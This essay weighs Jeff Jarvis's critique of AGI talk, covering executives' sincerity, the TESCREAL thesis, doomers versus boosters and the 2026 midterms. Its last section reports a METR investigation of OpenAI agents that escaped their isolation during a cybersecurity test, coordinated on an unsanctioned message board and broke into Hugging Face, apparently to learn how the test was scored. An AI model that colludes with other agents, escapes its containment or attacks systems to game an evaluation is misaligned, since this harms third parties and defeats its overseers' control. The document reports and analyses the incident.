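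The coverage of Huang's announcement doesn't fit the charge very well. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, makes Jarvis's point about self-interest. TechRadar's headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*, continued with "I'm done buying into the hype".

Those are technology sites with knowledgeable readers, so the BBC is probably a better test. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) describes waiting to go on air while the BBC played clips of Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders, none of whom he found credible. He didn't blame the BBC. Prominent people had made claims the public might want to know about, and the program gave him a chance to rebut them. Jarvis could fairly answer that the executives still set the subject and the critic only got to respond.

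A few examples can't show how the press behaves as a whole. That would take a count of how often reporters quote an executive on AGI without asking for a definition or mentioning what the executive sells. Jarvis himself argued in 2023 that publishers have their own reasons to print frightening stories about AI, and if he is right, such stories aren't good evidence that AI companies planted them.

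### The case for sincerity

Ben Goertzel and others were pursuing AGI long before anyone could make money from it. The founders of OpenAI came later, but some of them also seem to have believed in AGI before they started the company.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces his interest in AI to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. At Harvard he asked to do AI research, but the language programs of the time depended on hand-written rules, and he thought they would never lead to AGI. Later, while working at the payments company Stripe, he ran a weekly reading group on AI safety and decided that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*,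 Altman says he has believed in the importance of building AGI since before OpenAI was founded. His interviewer pointed out that Altman had only recently taken over Y Combinator, a startup investor, at the time and was putting one of Silicon Valley's most coveted jobs at risk.

These recollections come from men with a company to promote, and Brockman gave his during launch week. Former colleagues could at least confirm his reading group.

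Even without a product, OpenAI needed researchers and a great deal of money, and a grand mission helps attract both. Hao came to think that the founders chose a nonprofit structure partly out of ego, to signal that they were "the good guys", and that they had always wanted to be the first to reach AGI.

Some of the better evidence that AI company leaders mean what they say about AGI comes from their critics. Hanna and Bender mention that Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, which they take as a sign of mysticism. But the chants were directed at employees rather than customers, which suggests belief more than salesmanship. The infighting that Hao describes also suggests sincerity, because people rarely fight so hard over the meaning of a slogan that none of them believes.

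### Telling belief from salesmanship

Self-selection makes it hard to tell whether company leaders believe their claims about AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is close has a strong reason to start an AI company, while someone who thinks it's a fantasy usually does something else. Belief and financial interest would therefore go together even if nobody lied. Once the company exists, its founders also have billions of dollars at stake, which gives them a reason not to change their minds.

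Private documents would help show whether executives believe their claims about AGI, particularly if they gave investors or each other a much later date than they gave the public. Statements against the speaker's own interest would help too. Hassabis said in January 2026 that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, although Google also sells AI. Jarvis's view of company heads as self-serving doesn't easily explain that. OpenAI would sacrifice more if it kept its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Keeping that promise would be strong evidence of belief in the mission. Heavy spending on data centers is weaker evidence, because much of the money belongs to other people and the investment could be profitable without AGI.

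Company leaders could also commit to a test in advance. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have proposed ten difficult tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general ability. An executive who named a test like that, with a date, would risk being embarrassingly wrong. At the Astra briefing, Brockman instead described AGI as a "spiritual concept", which no test could prove wrong.

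None of this would settle whether the claims are true. Huang may believe that AGI has arrived, and saying so may sell chips, but neither shows whether Astra can match people across most mental tasks. Skeptics have interests too. Yann LeCun, whose attack on AGI Jarvis endorses, runs a company built on a rival approach, but that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

In her discussion of China, Hao shows a better way to handle a self-serving claim, which is to check it against what happened. She says Silicon Valley promised that the American lead would grow if Washington left American AI companies unregulated and restricted exports to China. She points out that the gap shrank instead. Her evidence isn't conclusive, because the gap might have shrunk even faster without the restrictions.

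## Do those who promise AGI and those who fear it share one worldview?

Jarvis thinks one ideology, TESCREAL, unites the AI executives who promise paradise with the people who predict extinction. He uses it to explain why the people who run AI companies might believe at least some of what they say. In the essay that Downes summarized, he wrote that "überwealthy zealots" have the money and political access to pursue it.

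### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL. Torres explains in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that the two were tired of repeating a messy list of words and settled for a single clunky one. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

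| Ideology | Central idea |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with much longer lives or new senses |
| Extropianism | An optimistic 1990s branch of transhumanism that wanted to push back every limit on life and intelligence |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and people should help bring that about safely |
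| Cosmism (modern) | Humans should merge with their machines and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better; the online community built on this idea also worries about AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to work out how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live then |

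*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes a paper by Gebru and Torres, who studied histories of eugenics, reporting on who funds whom, and the writings of leading AGI advocates. They argue that all seven ideologies in the bundle are closely tied to transhumanism, which eugenicists developed in the twentieth century. The movements share many of the same members and billionaire funders, and they expect AI to bring either utopia or apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also find the old eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ throughout the movements.

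The strongest part of this evidence is the overlap in people. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Nick Bostrom took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and later supplied some of longtermism's main arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known person predicting AI doom, founded an institute to bring about the singularity and later the website where the Rationalist community formed. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

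The link to eugenics is weaker. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist, but his views aren't evidence of what someone who wants longer lives for everybody believes today. Gebru and Torres also quote offensive statements by prominent members, which are fair evidence about those members.

Torres, who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, makes a stronger claim. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) writes that every major AI company in the race "directly emerged" from the movement, that the founders wanted a cosmic utopia, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT. If that is right, Jarvis can't also treat the early talk of AGI as mainly a sales pitch.

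### Jarvis's glossary

On November 9, 2026, Jarvis published his glossary, which contrasts what ordinary people mean by certain words with what "AI cultists" mean. Most people use "future" for next month, the next election or maybe the next generation. Jarvis says the cultists use it for 10⁵⁴ people who haven't been born. He says they also count minds uploaded to computers as "human," extend "environment" from the Earth to a universe they hope to colonize, and use "doom" for a machine so powerful that its makers can't control it.

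"Safety" matters most to him, because he thinks the companies use the word to change the subject. In a 2024 blog post he listed the dangers he would rather discuss, including biased output, fraud, harm to the workers who clean up training data, and damage to the environment. The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates AI safety from AI doom; see Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

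The entries add up to an argument:

1. Boosters and doomers both expect machines to surpass people.
2. Both weigh people alive today against a vast future population, and the future population wins.
3. AI insiders conclude that they should control the technology.

The glossary also gets some history wrong. Jarvis says Bostrom "was ousted" along with his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when racist emails from his past came to light. Bostrom apologized in January 2023 for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent. But the institute's final report describes a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. The email may have hurt its chances of survival, but the conflict began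 more than two years before the email became public.

### The forecast and the future people

Boosters and doomers share a forecast. Just Tech describes both as expecting a "Singularity", after which boosters foresee abundance and doomers foresee disaster. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts talk about AI by its view of whether AI is good or bad, how well AI works, and where AI is heading. Boosters and doomers disagree on the first but can agree on the other two.

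People can share a forecast without sharing an ideology, though. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, decades before these movements took their current form. Jensen Huang, who has twice declared that AGI has arrived, plainly promotes AI, but he doesn't sound like someone who believes in mind uploading. He told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

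The claim about future people depends on Bostrom's number, which Jarvis misreports. In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁴ *life-years*, mostly lived by minds running on computers. He converted this to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, a hundredth of Jarvis's figure. His estimate for biological humans spreading through space was 10³⁴ life-years. Jarvis links the number to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, but MacAskill's illustration is 80 trillion future people if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species.

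The reasoning is no less alarming with the corrected number. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a trillionth of a trillionth saves 10²⁸ lives on average, roughly a billion billion times the number of people alive today. Anyone who took that calculation at face value could justify neglecting almost any present suffering. MacAskill doesn't do this. He calls the long-term future a key priority rather than the only one, and he opposes doing harm for the sake of a better outcome.

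Jarvis's example of this way of thinking is a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, choosing between two charities, judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's". Readers may find that repellent, but it has nothing to do with longtermism, because both charities helped people who were alive at the time. Health economists have also weighted lives by age when deciding how to spend limited money. Jarvis calls Amodei's reasoning "the bridge" to eugenics, which is far-fetched.

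The larger problem is that the fear of extinction doesn't depend on concern for future people. About eight billion people are alive now, and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AI would kill them all. If he were right, even a person who cared only about the next ten years would have an excellent reason to worry.

Torres has a better argument for a difference in values. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Under that definition, machines replacing us and flourishing might not count as a catastrophe. Torres therefore warns that even an AI that did exactly what TESCREAL believers wanted would probably end our species, and cites Elon Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. Jarvis is right that "human" and "doom" have changed their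 meanings for anyone who would welcome such a replacement, but many people who fear AI want humans to survive.

### Who should control the technology

Jarvis says doomers think their technology could destroy humanity and "that's why they should be given unfettered control over it". Some AI companies reason a little like this. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #85* that safety advocates are split between persuading developers to stop and helping the ones they consider most responsible stay ahead.

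"Unfettered" goes too far, however, because the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September 2026, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Jarvis could answer that they want to write the laws themselves, as he alleged in 2024. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) calls the executives' warnings misdirection, because Altman and Amodei talk like "passive witnesses" to a danger that someone else should prevent. A company that fears its own product can stop making it. The usual answer is that a less careful rival would carry on, but believing this also serves the company's interests.

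Yudkowsky doesn't fit the argument, because he wants a ban that would take the technology away from the companies. He puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, and he and his co-author Nate Soares want frontier AI research banned worldwide and indefinitely, according to an essay in Arc.

Jarvis acknowledges that Yudkowsky wants AI stopped until we're ready, but says he otherwise wants it "destroyed with thermonuclear weapons". Yudkowsky didn't propose using nuclear weapons against AI. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an international agreement to limit the computing power anyone could use to train AI. He said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. That position is still extreme, and Jarvis could have reported it accurately and kept most of his point.

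Jarvis's view has two good defenses. Torres, whose review Arc cites, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares still think a benevolent superintelligence may be possible, so they share the boosters' long-run hope. That's true, but it hardly matters to a government deciding whether to allow the next training run. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, says that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation, since both make AI seem enormously powerful. He may be right about the effect of a book like Yudkowsky's, but that doesn't show that the two groups believe the same things, and a ban would be terrible for AI companies' business.

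### Why Jarvis objects to Politico's "doomers"

Jarvis wrote the glossary because of a *Politico* headline that presented "AI doomers" as winners of the midterms. To him the doomers are "the bad guys", insiders who say their own technology could kill everyone. He thought *Politico* had credited these insiders with a victory that belonged to the voters and campaigners who opposed the AI industry. Other writers use the word the same way, including in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, which presents Altman as "Exhibit A".

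Much of the evidence from the election supports him. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. You can vote against a data center because of your electricity bill without having an opinion about superintelligence. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

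But some of the winners really were worried about extinction. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that AI safety groups had become a major source of campaign money. Gage treats these groups as a separate faction from the "AI Populists" and puts the two factions' combined spending at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the "Tech Right". The Tech Right's main network had $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Anna Brockman. Boosters and doomers spent a lot of money campaigning against each other, which counts against the idea that they share one ideology.

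Jarvis could cite *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) as evidence that insiders do influence the public alarm. This supports his argument about language, but makes it harder to say that *Politico*'s winners had nothing to do with doomers.

Another problem with Jarvis's definition of a doomer is that it excludes Yudkowsky, who doesn't sell AI or want control of it, even though the glossary calls him Doomerism's "primary prophet". The common definition is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. It covers both Yudkowsky and a worried executive, and leaves open whether either is a villain.

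### Fear outside the movement

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, both warn that AI could cause human extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has put the chance at 10% to 20% within thirty years. Neither man came to AI through the movements in the acronym. The public is worried too. Hashim and colleagues cite a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

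Jarvis's best reply is that the fear spread outward from the insiders. When Hinton, Bengio and others published a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* in 2024, he suggested that they had uncritically accepted the movement's assumptions. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes the broader claim that the AI industry imposed the extinction story. The polling gives this some support, since 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". People who learned the fear from Altman aren't independent evidence that he's right. However, Turing's warning came long before the industry, and Hinton and Bengio have their own technical reasons that Jarvis would need to answer.

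Tracing the fear of AGI to a strange internet community wouldn't show that it's false. But where a belief came from can affect how much weight to give the people who hold it. A hundred researchers who all got their view from the same book count for much less than a hundred who reached it separately. So the TESCREAL thesis is a reason to discount a long list of signatures on an open letter, and then to look at the arguments.

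### Whether the seven ideologies are one thing

In a 2023 essay, the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes and the cognitive scientist Eli Sennesh called the acronym TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that ties separate philosophies to a few billionaires and leaves out each one's progressive wing. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Brennan also notes that the label covers both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, who wants AI research to go faster.

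Torres replies that a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, so an effective altruist who buys mosquito nets and ignores AI doesn't qualify. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. Members of the same movement can also be bitter enemies, as Catholics and Protestants were when they fought wars despite their shared belief in heaven.

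That is a reasonable defense of the acronym as history, but the acronym works less well for predicting what someone will do. Truthdig presents the bundle as essential to understanding both the billions going into AI and the 2023 call to pause its development for six months. If the same ideology leads to both, you can infer that someone who holds it thinks AI is extremely important, but you still know very little about whether they would build it. Jarvis's argument depends on the ideology leading to control by the companies, and it often doesn't.

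### What the 2026 break-in shows

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI thought it had isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

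This is a problem for Jarvis, who argued in 2024 that the internet's problems have "everything to do with human misuse" and expected the same of AI. Misuse is common. Hashim and colleagues report that security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI, and Barrett describes criminals and state-backed groups using Anthropic's models to design weapons. But in July nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They also got past the limits OpenAI had set, so LeCun's confidence that developers can limit a system's power looks optimistic, at least for systems like these.

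The break-in is still far from what Yudkowsky predicts. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That isn't evidence of a motive to hurt anyone or take over, and breaking into one company's systems is far easier than overpowering humanity. The break-in does support one part of the doomers' argument, that a capable system can pursue an ordinary goal by means its makers never wanted. The two sides disagree about how much worse this gets as systems improve, and one incident can't settle that.

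You can want someone held responsible without accepting either side's view. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit seeks "safety" in the sense Jarvis prefers, with a company answering for what its product did, but it concerns the kind of runaway behavior that the doomers have been warning about.
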